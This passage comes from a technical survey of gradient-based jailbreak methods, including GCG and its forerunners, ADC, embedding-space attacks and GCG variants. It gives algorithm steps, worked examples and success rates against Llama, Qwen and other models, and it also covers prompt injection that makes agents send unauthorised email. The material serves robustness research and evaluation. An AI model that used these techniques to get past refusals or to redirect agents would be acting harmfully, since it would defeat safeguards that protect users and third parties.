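where g is the gradient with respect to x and z makes the weights sum to one. The result is always on the simplex, so it needs no separate projection. If ηg is 0 for A and 0.69 for B, B's weight halves relative to A's and a 60/40 mixture becomes 75/25. This is the steepest-descent calculation from the section on optimisers with a different measure of step size, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one.

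Biswas and colleagues prove that the method converges to a point of zero gradient if the loss is smooth and the steps are small. The 60/40 mixture in the example is also a point of zero gradient, so convergence implies nothing about the loss after rounding. The proof also doesn't cover the version they ran, which replaces g with Adam's rescaled average, m̂/(√v̂ + ε). To bring the weights closer to a corner, they add a penalty proportional to the negative logarithm of the largest weight and increase it during the search.

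In a test of 200 harmful requests on Llama 2, an attack counted as successful only if two judge models both rated the reply harmful. Exponentiated gradient descent succeeded on 20.5% of the requests, GCG on 13.5% and simplex PGD on 8.5%. The PGD figure comes from a reimplementation, so it may understate the original method's success rate. A soft-prompt attack whose vectors were rounded to the nearest tokens at the end succeeded on 6%.

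**Adaptive dense-to-sparse optimisation.** ADC, from Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, ties the amount of mixing to the progress of the attack. After each step, it keeps only the S largest weights at each position and rescales them to sum to one, with

S = exp(number of target tokens that the model predicts wrongly)

When three target tokens are wrong, S is about 20, so the optimiser can keep about 20 tokens at each suffix position. When one is wrong, S is 2.7, so the algorithm keeps three tokens at 14 of the 20 positions and two at the other six. When all the target tokens are right, S is 1, so each position keeps a single token and the suffix is real text.

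ADC uses gradient descent with momentum and a constant learning rate of 10. Hu and colleagues avoid softmax logits because the derivative with respect to a logit is proportional to the token's weight, so a token whose weight has fallen close to zero can hardly recover. Adam should reduce this problem, since it takes full-sized steps even when the gradient is tiny, as long as it is steady. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) combines Adam with softmax weights to recover an unknown prompt from a model's output.

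On Llama 2, ADC succeeded on 96.2% of requests, compared with 53.8% for GCG, and used slightly less computation. When the limit S was fixed at 1, 2 or 3 rather than allowed to change, ADC's success rate fell to 29%, 62% and 0% respectively. Without momentum, it fell to 4%. Hu and colleagues suggest that any single gradient is a poor guide under a sparsity constraint, and that momentum helps by combining many gradients.

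ADC did less well when the model had to reproduce a chosen string exactly. It succeeded in 33% of cases on Llama 2, against 41% for GCG. A hybrid that ran ADC first, then up to 100 steps of GCG if ADC failed, reached 75%. The relaxation seems to be good at getting near a solution that exact token swaps are better at reaching.

| Method | What it optimises | How it returns to tokens | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
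| Prompt tuning | Embedding vectors | It does not | Adafactor |
| PEZ | Embedding vectors | Nearest token, before each gradient | AdamW |
| GBDA | Logits | Random sampling at the end | Adam |
| Simplex PGD | Token weights | Heaviest token, after each step | Adam |
| Exponentiated gradient | Token weights | Heaviest token, after each step | Multiplicative steps with Adam's scaling |
| ADC | Token weights | Fewer tokens per position as the target gets closer | Momentum |

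### Attacks that stay in embedding space

An attacker who runs an open-weight model can feed vectors straight into it and has no need to round. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, appended continuous vectors e to a harmful request and minimised the token-forcing loss with

e ← e − α sign(∇L), with the gradient taken with respect to e

This is projected gradient descent (PGD) without the projection, because the vectors could move any distance. In the experiments, sign descent was more stable than plain gradient descent, momentum or Adam.

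The attack needed nine steps on average to get an affirmative reply, which is fast enough for use in adversarial training. It succeeded on between 99% and 100% of requests on every model, where success means that at least one step of the optimisation produced a reply without a refusal phrase. On Llama 2, counting only the reply at the step where the target first appeared lowers the rate from 100% to 68.5%.

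Stricter judging lowers the figures much further. Li and colleagues reran the attack on four models and counted a reply as harmful only if GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both classified it as harmful. The attack succeeded on 18% to 49% of requests in AdvBench, a standard set. On Llama 3.2, 83% of replies contained no refusal phrase, but only 18% counted as harmful. Li and colleagues' own attack, which alters the embeddings of the request instead of appending new ones, reached 72% to 79% under the same rule.

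Defences have not worked well either. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that unrestricted embedding attacks almost always succeeded against every defence it tested. The successful attacks barely changed the length or direction of the embedding vectors. The researchers could compare the defences only by limiting the attacker to changing a fraction of each vector's entries, such as 112 of 3,584 on Gemma 2 9B.

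The attacker may not need a gradient. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) added random noise to a request's embeddings and tried again with fresh noise until the model gave a harmful answer. This worked for all 100 test requests on each of six models with up to 9 billion parameters. Two of the models complied with almost every request even without noise, but Llama 3.1 8B had answered only 8 in 20 attempts each before noise was added, and then answered all 100 within 16 attempts each. Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 93 requests within 20 attempts each, and the rest took up to 160.

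These results suggest that refusal is fragile even when the ability to answer is intact. Safety training uses real text, so it tests the model only at the points real tokens occupy. Many nearby points apparently still lead to an answer. A text prompt with the same effect may not exist, because the low loss may lie between tokens, as in the toy example. When a text solution is possible, discrete search can come close to the continuous result. Akar's soft vectors, trained with Adam, got Gemma to answer in German 93% to 97% of the time, depending on the strength of the steering vector, compared with 87% for the whole-token suffixes described earlier.

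Embedding attacks can also show whether a model still holds information that its developers tried to remove. Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The original model answered 34.5% of the test questions correctly and the altered one 3.6%, but under attack the altered model gave a correct answer to as many as 30.9%. Much of the knowledge was evidently still in the weights. Sampling 100 varied answers to each question also recovered much of it without an attack, producing a correct answer for 27.8% of the questions.

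None of this works through a text-only interface. The provider's software converts the user's text into tokens and looks up their embeddings, so every vector that enters the model is a row of the embedding table. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, give this as a reason to search for real tokens when the target is a proprietary model. An attacker also can't reliably transfer a soft prompt from an open model because models differ in the size and meaning of their embeddings, as Wen and colleagues note.

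People who can insert vectors usually have the weights, and could remove the refusals by fine-tuning instead. Embedding attacks mainly reduce the computation needed. Schwinn and colleagues optimised one set of vectors for 90 steps on 130 requests, and it worked on 93.6% of the other requests, compared with 88.8% for a model they had fine-tuned for 50 steps. A service that accepts images gives its users a continuous input, but they can reach only the vectors that the vision encoder can produce from an image.

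## Greedy Coordinate Gradient and its forerunners

An attacker who needs real tokens can avoid rounding by keeping the prompt in real tokens throughout the search and using the gradient only to find candidate token swaps. GCG works this way. Zou and colleagues built it in 2023 from ideas that other researchers had developed for fooling text classifiers and for finding out what language models know.

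### From character flips to prompt tokens

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a classifier that read news stories one character at a time. Changing a character from a to b takes the 1 out of a's entry in the one-hot vector and puts it in b's. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector, the estimated change in the loss is therefore

g_b − g_a

One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every possible character at every position, whereas exact values would need a separate forward pass for each swap. If we measure a change by the sum of its absolute values, every swap has size 2. The swap with the best estimate is then the steepest step of that size that ends on a real character. An image attacker limited by the same measure puts the whole change into one pixel value.

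To combine several swaps, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising sequences of changes and extends each by one more swap. It recomputes the gradient after every change and ranks sequences by the sum of their estimates, never by their exact loss. The attack made the classifier at least 90% confident in a wrong label on more than 90% of the stories. When it only had to push that confidence above 50%, it changed 4.2% of the characters on average. People's median accuracy at labelling the stories fell only from 87.5% to 85.7% after the changes. The estimates were also quick enough to compute during training. After Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a classifier on altered text, the attack's success rate fell from 98% to 69%.

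Whole words were much harder to replace, because the replacement had to keep the meaning of the sentence. The researchers therefore allowed only words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they found adversarial examples for just 2% of the film reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. A jailbreak suffix has no meaning to preserve, so later attacks could drop these rules and search the whole vocabulary.

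Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, made two changes. They averaged the loss over a batch of inputs to find one short string, or trigger, that works on any of them. They also used the gradient-based estimate only to shortlist between 20 and 100 tokens for each position. The search then goes through the trigger from left to right, runs the model on the shortlisted tokens, and keeps the ones with the lowest exact loss. Testing more of the shortlist greatly improved the attack on a sentiment classifier. The researchers also tried moving each embedding along the gradient and projecting it to the nearest token, but this converged more slowly.

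Three trigger words in front of positive film reviews cut the sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86% to 29%. Another classifier had to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first or contradicts it. For pairs in which the second sentence did follow, putting "nobody" in front of it made the classifier label 99% as contradictions. "Nobody" is strongly associated with contradictions in the training data, so the search had found a shortcut that the classifier had learned. Wallace and colleagues also used a loss based on 30 offensive statements to find a trigger for GPT-2, a text generator. Of 100 texts they sampled after this trigger, 63 were explicitly racist.

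*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used almost the same search for a harmless purpose, to find out what BERT and RoBERTa, models that fill in blanks in a text, had learned in pretraining. It looks for trigger tokens that raise the probability of the correct answer. At each step, it takes one trigger position, shortlists the k tokens estimated to raise that probability most, runs the model once with each, and keeps the best.

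As in ordinary training, the search computes the shortlist on one batch of examples, tests the tokens on another, and returns the prompt that did best on held-out data. Shin and colleagues also barred the search from using proper nouns and known answers in the fact-finding prompts, since it could otherwise have written a common answer into the prompt. The prompts it found improved results without changing either model's weights. BERT recalled 43% of the facts in a standard test, compared with 34% for the best earlier method that used a single prompt, and RoBERTa classified film reviews with 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for a handwritten prompt.

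### One step of GCG

GCG keeps AutoPrompt's shortlist and exact tests but takes its candidates from every position at once. A step has five parts:

1. Run the model on the request, the current suffix and the target, and backpropagate the token-forcing loss to the one-hot vectors of the suffix.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the most negative gradient entries. The term g_a from HotFlip's formula is unnecessary here because it is the same for every candidate at a given position.
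3. Build B candidate suffixes. Each is a copy of the current suffix in which a randomly chosen token from the shortlist replaces the token at a randomly chosen position.
4. Run the model on all B candidates and compute the exact loss of each.
5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new suffix.

Zou and colleagues used 20 suffix tokens, k = 256 and B = 512. The shortlists contain 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps, each equally likely to enter the batch, so even the swap that the gradient ranks first has only about a 10% chance of being tested in a given step.

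| Method | Goal | Positions considered in one step | How it chooses the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Make a classifier err on one text | All | Estimated change in loss |
| Universal triggers | Find one string that works on any input | One after another, from left to right | Exact loss of shortlisted tokens |
| AutoPrompt | Find out what a model knows | One | Exact loss of shortlisted tokens |
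| GCG | Make a chat model comply | All | Exact loss of a random sample from the shortlists |

The name refers to greedy coordinate descent, which changes one variable at a time and always picks the change that lowers the loss most. Doing this exactly would require testing every single-token swap. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000, that is about 640,000 runs of the model per step, whereas GCG uses 512. When no candidate improves on the current suffix, coordinate descent would keep that suffix, but GCG's published pseudocode still moves to the best candidate in the batch.

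A training step begins with the same forward and backward pass as a GCG step. The optimiser then changes every weight slightly and moves on to the next batch, usually without checking whether the loss on the old batch fell. GCG changes only one of the 20 tokens in its suffix. Because tokens are discrete, it can't make that change small, so it has no learning rate and instead tests hundreds of candidate replacements before choosing one. The backward pass takes most of the computation in a training step, but less than 1% in a GCG step.

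### A search with four tokens

Take a suffix of two tokens, a vocabulary of four words, and the target "Tea is ready". Let the embeddings be single numbers: −1 for "pot", 0 for "cup", 1 for "milk" and 2 for "leaf". With u and v for the embeddings at the two positions, let the loss be

L(u, v) = 0.1 + 0.5(u − v − 1)² + 0.1(u + v − 3)²

The search starts from "cup cup", where the loss is 1.5. The derivatives there are −1.6 for u and 0.4 for v, and multiplying them by the change in embedding gives the estimate for each swap:

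| New suffix | Estimated change in loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| leaf cup | −3.2 | 0.7 |
| milk cup | −1.6 | 0.5 |
| pot cup | +1.6 | 3.7 |
| cup pot | −0.4 | 1.7 |
| cup milk | +0.4 | 2.5 |
| cup leaf | +0.8 | 4.7 |

The gradient-based estimate of the loss is lowest for "leaf cup", at −1.7. This value is impossible, because the negative logarithm of a probability is never below zero. The gradient measures the slope at "cup", but the loss stops falling at u = 1.33 and starts rising again before u reaches "leaf".

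Suppose k = 2 and swaps of a token for itself are excluded. The shortlist is then "leaf" and "milk" for the first position, and "pot" and "milk" for the second. Suppose also that the random batch consists of "leaf cup", "milk cup" and "cup pot". Their exact losses are 0.7, 0.5 and 1.7, so GCG moves to "milk cup", and the probability of the target rises from 22% to 61%. A search that used only the estimates would have chosen "leaf cup" and reached 50%. AutoPrompt would also have found "milk cup" if it had been working on the first position, but a step at the second position would have gained nothing, because no swap there lowers the loss.

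Every single-word swap from "milk cup" raises the loss, so coordinate descent would stop there. The best of the 16 possible suffixes is "leaf milk", with a loss of 0.1, but it differs from "milk cup" in both positions. GCG must make a swap even when the loss rises, and its best options are "leaf cup" and "milk milk", both with a loss of 0.7. One more swap from either leads to "leaf milk".

The same rule would force the search to leave "leaf milk" again at the next step, so a program should record the best suffix found so far. Zou and colleagues did this when they built suffixes to try on other models, taking the suffix with the lowest loss from each run.

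### Why it helps to sample every position

The choice of positions matters even when AutoPrompt and GCG test the same number of candidates per step. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) explain why in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, which studies attacks on search systems where the attacker plants a passage that the system will return for many different queries. Suppose the passage has 30 tokens and the attacker can run 150 tests per step. Testing the gradient's top five tokens at each of the 30 positions should give better candidates than testing the top 150 at one position, because most of those 150 rank far down the list. A search that picks one position at random can also return to a position where it has just failed and repeat the same tests.

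Su and colleagues' method tests the top few tokens at every position, and tries the next few if none of them lowers the loss. It succeeded 15 to 17 percentage points more often than the single-position search against one retrieval model. Trying these further tokens may account for part of the gain. Su and colleagues call the single-position search "HotFlip", as do other papers on planted passages, but it is closer to AutoPrompt, because the original HotFlip compared swaps at all positions.

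### What the search costs

At the published settings, a full run of GCG tests 512 candidates in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all. It makes one swap per step, so it changes each position in a 20-token suffix 25 times on average. With a vocabulary of 32,000, such a suffix has 32,000²⁰ possible values, or about 10⁹⁰. The search therefore tests only a tiny share of them, and it can succeed only if good suffixes are plentiful and the steps lead towards them. Some evidence suggests that they are plentiful, since Wallace and colleagues' trigger search reached similar losses from several random starting points.

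If each test involves about 100 tokens, the whole run processes 26 million tokens. That is far fewer than the trillions in a training run, but still a lot of computation for one prompt. In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) needed about 64 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to run their version of GCG on 100 requests.

Many runs can stop early. In *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), the search ended as soon as GPT-4 judged a reply harmful. Successful runs took an average of 138 steps on Llama 2 7B and 23 on Vicuna 7B.

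### The results of 2023

GCG confirmed the conjecture by Carlini and colleagues that a better text attack would succeed against chat models, at least for the open models of the time. Zou and colleagues compared GCG with three earlier methods on two tasks, with 100 cases each. The model had to output a given harmful string exactly in the first task, and make a reasonable attempt to fulfil a harmful request in the second.

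| Method | Exact string, Vicuna 7B | Exact string, Llama 2 7B | Request, Vicuna 7B | Request, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 99% | 56% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 95% | 45% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

The comparison with AutoPrompt is the most informative, because both methods had the same shortlist size and number of tests per step. Sampling all positions made a very large difference on exact strings and a much smaller one on requests. The strings averaged 16 tokens, and the model had to get every token right. On Vicuna, the final loss was only slightly lower with GCG (0.1) than with AutoPrompt (0.5), but success on exact strings was 88% rather than 25%. A request leaves the model free to comply in its own words, and on Vicuna even AutoPrompt was usually good enough.

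PEZ and GBDA, the relaxation methods from the previous section, ran Adam with a decaying learning rate from 16 random starting points and kept the best result. All four methods ran for 500 steps, but GCG used roughly ten times as much computation as PEZ or GBDA, if each of their 16 sequences needed one forward and one backward pass per step. This probably doesn't explain all of GCG's advantage, because GCG also did much better than GBDA when Geisler and colleagues gave both the same computing time. But simplex PGD slightly outperformed GCG in that test, so the poor results of PEZ and GBDA in 2023 don't show that continuous methods in general perform poorly.

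Zou and colleagues also used the search to find a single suffix for 25 requests, then tried such suffixes on commercial models. A later section covers how well the suffixes transferred.

### Where in the prompt the tokens go

GCG normally puts its tokens after the request, but the algorithm can optimise tokens at any positions it is given. Wallace and colleagues had already found that placement matters. They tested triggers built for the front of a passage on a question-answering model, then moved them to the end. The success rate fell from 39% to 14% for "when" questions but rose from 32% to 37% for "why" questions.

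Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran GCG on 100 harmful requests with the tokens either before or after the request, and used GPT-4 as judge:

| Model | Tokens before the request | Tokens after the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 94% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna 7B | 83% | 91% |

The suffix did better on four of the five models, with Qwen2.5 a clear exception. With 100 requests, the gaps for DeepSeek and Llama 2 could easily be chance. Eddoubi and colleagues also tried each string in both positions and counted the attack as successful if either worked. On Vicuna, this raised the success rate for strings optimised as prefixes from 83% to 99%. They conclude that testing one fixed position understates the risk. That is true for an attacker who can try both, but some of the increase comes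 from having a second attempt.

Jeong and colleagues also tested positions inside the request. For each of 50 requests, they inserted five adversarial tokens into every possible gap in turn and ran 100 steps of GCG on Llama 2 7B, far fewer than in a normal attack. The end of the request never had the lowest final loss. If position made no difference and each request had 15 gaps, the end would have the lowest loss in only about three of the 50 requests, so the result is less striking than it seems.

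Their full method, SlotGCG, gives better evidence. It inserts a probe token into every gap, runs the model once, and measures how much attention each probe receives from the formatting tokens just before the reply. It then allots more adversarial tokens to the gaps whose probes received more attention, and GCG runs as usual. The success rate rose from 52% to 80% on Llama 2 7B and from 56% to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B, and successful runs on Llama 2 took 41 steps on average instead of 138. The rate did not change on Mistral or Qwen2.5, where GCG already succeeded in 86% and 68% of cases.

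Attention may not be the reason. In Eddoubi and colleagues' prefix attacks, most layers gave more attention to the request than to the adversarial tokens, even when the attack worked. Spreading the tokens out also breaks up the wording of the request, which might make it harder for the model to recognise the request as harmful.

The placement of adversarial tokens also affects how well defences work. One defence deletes tokens from the end of a prompt and checks what is left with a safety filter. In tests by Jeong and colleagues, it stopped every ordinary GCG suffix but let through 52% of the spread-out attacks. A filter that rejects improbable text stopped every attack of both kinds.

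In a prompt injection, the attacker writes both the instruction and the adversarial tokens, and can put tokens on both sides of the instruction. In preliminary tests for *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found that this placement worked best. They used GCG to make agents carry out actions such as sending an unauthorised email. Their target was a sentence in which the agent announces the action, rather than the exact command, which is long and can be broken by a single wrong character. Like Geisler and colleagues, they checked whether tokens would change when written out and tokenised again, and they rejected any swap that failed.

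### GCG on newer models

GCG has become a standard baseline, and *Claudini* (2026), a study of automatically designed attacks, counts more than 30 descendants. Its success on newer open-weight models varies widely. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested three models of very different sizes, including GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The table sets their results for ordinary GCG beside those of the other studies:

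| Model | Success rate | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 63% | Tan and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40% | Tan and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4% | Tan and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45% | Eddoubi and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | Jeong and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Similar to the rate without an attack, which was below 7% | Dotsinski and Eustratiadis |
| Qwen3 4B, prompt injection | 24% | Hofer and colleagues |

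Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models resist GCG better, and suggest that the larger models' losses are harder to optimise. But they tested only three models, each from a different developer, which is too few to separate the effect of size from differences in safety training. They also ran only 200 steps with 100 candidates per step, about a thirteenth as many tests as in GCG's original settings, and larger models may need a longer search. On GPT-OSS, 12% of requests for harmful code succeeded, a higher rate than for the standard requests.

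The two results for Llama 3.1 8B differ too much to be due to chance, and Zhu and colleagues' 17% on the same model lies between them. Part of the difference probably comes from how the researchers counted successes. Jeong and colleagues had GPT-4 check replies during the search and stopped at the first harmful one, so the attack had many chances to succeed. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis judged one reply per request and ended the search after a number of steps without progress. They acknowledge that this may have weakened their version, and add that newer models have probably been trained against well-known attacks such as GCG.

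Even for the older Llama 2 7B, they found published success rates between 24% and 88%. The 88% comes from the test in which Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix for 25 requests. Their figure for suffixes optimised on single requests was 56%. The range for comparable tests is therefore narrower, but still wide enough that a success rate for GCG is hard to interpret without knowing the settings and the judge.

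In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), a suffix optimised on 25 requests made Qwen2.5 14B and 32B answer instead of refusing, but their answers were about unrelated subjects such as fitness tips. Their average harmfulness scores stayed below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with TAP for prompt injection. In TAP, a language model repeatedly rewrites the injected text in response to the agent's behaviour. TAP needs no access to the weights, yet it succeeded in 45% of attempts on Qwen3 4B, compared with 24% for GCG. The researchers attribute the gap to GCG's unstable optimisation when computation is limited. TAP also used a much stronger model, GPT-5, to write the injections.

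None of the models in these tests has more than 32 billion parameters, a fiftieth of the size of DeepSeek-V4. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well GCG would work against the largest open-weight models, where each of the 256,000 tests would also take far more compute.

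## How much the gradient adds to the search

In each step, GCG uses one backward pass through the model to shortlist token substitutions, then hundreds of forward passes to test candidates from the shortlist. If random candidates did just as well, an attacker wouldn't need the gradient, and someone who could see only the model's scores for each token could attack it nearly as effectively as someone who had the weights.

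### The estimate behind a token swap

Take one position in the suffix. Let e be the embedding of its current token, eᵥ the embedding of a candidate v, and Δ = eᵥ − e the jump from one to the other. Expanding the loss around e gives

L(eᵥ) = L(e) + ∇L·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ + …

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the embedding and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes along the way. GCG ranks candidates by the first-order term, ∇L·Δ, alone. This is HotFlip's estimate g_b − g_a in another form, because the one-hot gradient entry for a token is the dot product of ∇L with that token's embedding.

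Training relies on the same expansion, but an optimiser can shrink its steps. Halving Δ halves the first-order term and quarters the second-order one, so the estimate becomes accurate once the steps are small enough. A token swap can't be made smaller. In the four-word example from the previous section, replacing the first "cup" with a word whose embedding is higher by Δ changes the loss by exactly −1.6Δ + 0.6Δ²:

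| Change | Δ | First-order estimate | Second-order term | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small step, as in training | 0.01 | −0.016 | +0.00006 | −0.01594 |
| "cup" to "milk" | 1 | −1.6 | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| "cup" to "leaf" | 2 | −3.2 | +2.4 | −0.8 |
| "cup" to an imaginary fifth word | 3 | −4.8 | +5.4 | +0.6 |

For the small step, the estimate is wrong by less than half a percent. The fifth word has the lowest estimated loss, but choosing it would raise the loss. A real model adds thousands of dimensions and further terms to the expansion, so the error can be even larger. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) call the gradient "by no means an accurate estimation" of the loss after a swap in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, which is why GCG has to test its candidates.

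### Where the useful swaps rank

An inaccurate estimate could still rank tokens usefully. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) tested the ranking on Gemma 2 2B, but searched for short prompts that maximise the activation of a chosen internal feature, not for jailbreaks. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few directions out of many thousands. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one recognisable concept.

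The researchers took the prompts that GCG had passed through in earlier runs on 50 features. For each prompt, they drew 64 new swaps from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest and recorded which swaps raised the activation. Tokens near the top of this list were hardly more likely to help than those near the bottom, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. This matters because GCG keeps only the best candidate in each batch, so it benefits from occasional large gains.

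The even spread also applies only within the shortlist. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the top 1,024 are less than half a percent of it. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, the better ranks contained more of the helpful ones. The gradient therefore seems able to pick out a promising part of the vocabulary but is poor at ordering the tokens within it. That fits GCG's design, which samples from the shortlist at random instead of working down from the top.

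The gradient also missed some helpful swaps. The researchers drew another 64 swaps per prompt from tokens to which the model gave a high probability at that position. Some of the helpful ones were at the very bottom of the gradient's ranking, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens.

The gradient might help more with a jailbreak loss than in a search for prompts that activate a feature. Some features respond to a single word, so the search has almost no slope to follow until it finds that word. The probability of a target sentence likely depends at least a little on most tokens in the prompt.

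### Direction and step size

Xu and colleagues, whose *TAO-Attack* also penalises refusals, object that the dot product ∇L·Δ depends on both how well a swap lines up with the downhill direction and how far it moves, so a long move that is only partly downhill can rank above a short move straight downhill.

Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, the gradient is (−1, 0), and the loss changes by −Δ₁ + 0.2‖Δ‖²:

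| Candidate | Jump Δ | Length | Cosine with downhill direction | First-order estimate | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.6 | −3 | +2.0 |
| B | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.0 | −2 | −1.2 |

GCG's ranking prefers A, which raises the loss. A ranking by cosine prefers B.

The argument can be made more general. If M limits how fast the gradient can change, then

L(e + Δ) ≤ L(e) + ∇L·Δ + (M/2)‖Δ‖²

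If S is the first-order estimate of the decrease and C is the cosine, the length of the jump is S/(‖∇L‖C), so the last term is (M/2)(S/(‖∇L‖C))². For the same estimated decrease, doubling the cosine cuts the largest possible error to a quarter.

*TAO-Attack* therefore shortlists the 256 tokens with the highest cosine at each position, then samples from them with a probability that rises with S. This can't fix every error. In the four-word example, "milk" and "leaf" lie in the same direction from "cup", so both have a cosine of 1, and the sampling step would still favour "leaf".

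On Llama 2, changing only the ranking raised the success rate from 55% to 65% and cut the average number of steps from 702 to 620. Sampling by S without the cosine filter left the rate at 55%, so the gain came from the filter. Every success rate in this test is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that it used 20 requests, so the gain may be only two requests.

### Which positions to change

GCG randomly chooses which token positions to change. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAGIC, which uses the gradient for this choice too. It relies on g_a, the gradient entry for the token already in place, which GCG ignores. A positive entry means that a little less of the current token would lower the loss. Over 1,000 steps of GCG, the winning swaps usually replaced tokens with positive entries, so MAGIC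 changes only those. It also changes several at once. The number it changes is the square root of the number of eligible positions, so with nine eligible positions, each candidate replaces three tokens.

On Llama 2, MAGIC raised the success rate from 54% to 74% and cut the average time per request from about 76 minutes to 50. Much of this improvement may come from changing several tokens at once. An earlier method that also does this, but without the sign rule, reached 72%, just one fewer success in 50 requests. When the target sentence had the model describe its own answer as harmful, MAGIC did worse than GCG, at 64% against 82%.

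In principle, the sign of g_a is a doubtful guide. Adding the same vector to every embedding and subtracting it again inside the model could turn a positive g_a negative, yet it would leave the model's behaviour and all the differences g_b − g_a unchanged. The case for the rule therefore depends on how well it performs with models' actual embeddings.

### Filtering candidates with a smaller model

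Zhao and colleagues keep GCG's shortlist but add a cheaper filter between the gradient and the exact tests. Their method, Probe Sampling, runs all B candidates through a small "draft" model, such as GPT-2. It also runs a small random sample through the target model and measures how well the two models' rankings agree, as a score α between 0 and 1. The target model then tests only the draft model's favourites, of which the method keeps

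(1 − α)B/R

where R is a constant. With B = 512 and R = 8, perfect disagreement leaves 64 candidates and a score of 0.5 leaves 32.

Steps on Llama 2 ran 3.5 times as fast, and the success rate rose from 69% to 81%, counting any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the added randomness helped the search avoid dead ends, much as minibatch noise can in training. The draft model's errors differ in kind from the gradient's. Its loss is computed on the text after the swap, so it includes the full effect of the change, but on the draft model rather than the target, so the choice of draft model matters. In a separate comparison, the success rate was 91% with a pruned relative of Llama 2, 85% with GPT-2 and 57% with Flan-T5. The Flan-T5 result was worse than GCG without a filter.

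### Predicted gradients

If GCG needs only a rough shortlist, a rough gradient should be enough. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, which replaces the backward pass with a linear prediction, tests this. It runs GCG for 25 steps with exact gradients and again with predicted ones, using exact losses to choose the swap in both cases. The baseline is one completely random suffix per request.

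| Model and benchmark | Exact gradient | Predicted gradient | Random suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 49% | 51% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, JailbreakBench | 60% | 69% | 1% |
| Llama 2 7B, HarmBench | 17% | 19% | 8% |
| Llama 2 7B, JailbreakBench | 21% | 21% | 6% |

On a third model, Qwen3 4B, neither version exceeded 5%. The predicted gradients did about as well as the exact ones everywhere and made the attack 1.5 to 3 times as fast. The speedup would be smaller at GCG's original settings, where the backward pass takes less than 1% of the computation.

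The same substitution greatly weakened attacks on embeddings, which follow the gradient without testing alternatives. With ten steps of PGD on Qwen2.5, the success rate on HarmBench fell from 72% to 19%. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* attributes the weaker results of longer runs to errors that build up over the steps. In GCG, exact tests remove most bad suggestions before they affect the search.

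GCG and the random-suffix baseline differ by 43 percentage points on Qwen2.5, but that difference could come from the gradient, the exact tests or the search itself, because the baseline leaves out all three. Isolating the gradient's contribution requires a search that draws its candidates at random but still tests them.

### Random candidates at the same budget

Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) ran that comparison in *May I have your Attention?*, using a prompt injection test designed for two defences, StruQ and SecAlign, which train a model to ignore instructions in its data. The planted instruction was to print the word "Hacked", and the attack added a 20-token suffix.

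Both versions of the search started from the same random suffix and ran for 500 steps, computing the exact loss of 512 candidates at each step. One drew its candidates from the 256 tokens that the gradient ranked highest at each position, and the other from 256 random tokens. The researchers compared the lowest loss each version reached on 50 examples.

The gradient made almost no difference. As the researchers averaged over more runs per example, up to five, the mean gap went from 0.7 in favour of random candidates to 0.2 in favour of the gradient. The standard deviation across examples fell from 8.4 to 2.5, so the starting point and luck affected a single run far more than the gradient did. With 50 examples and a standard deviation of 2.5, the 95% margin of error on the mean is about 0.7, so the gradient's true advantage could be as large as 0.9, which would make the target about 2.5 times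 as likely.

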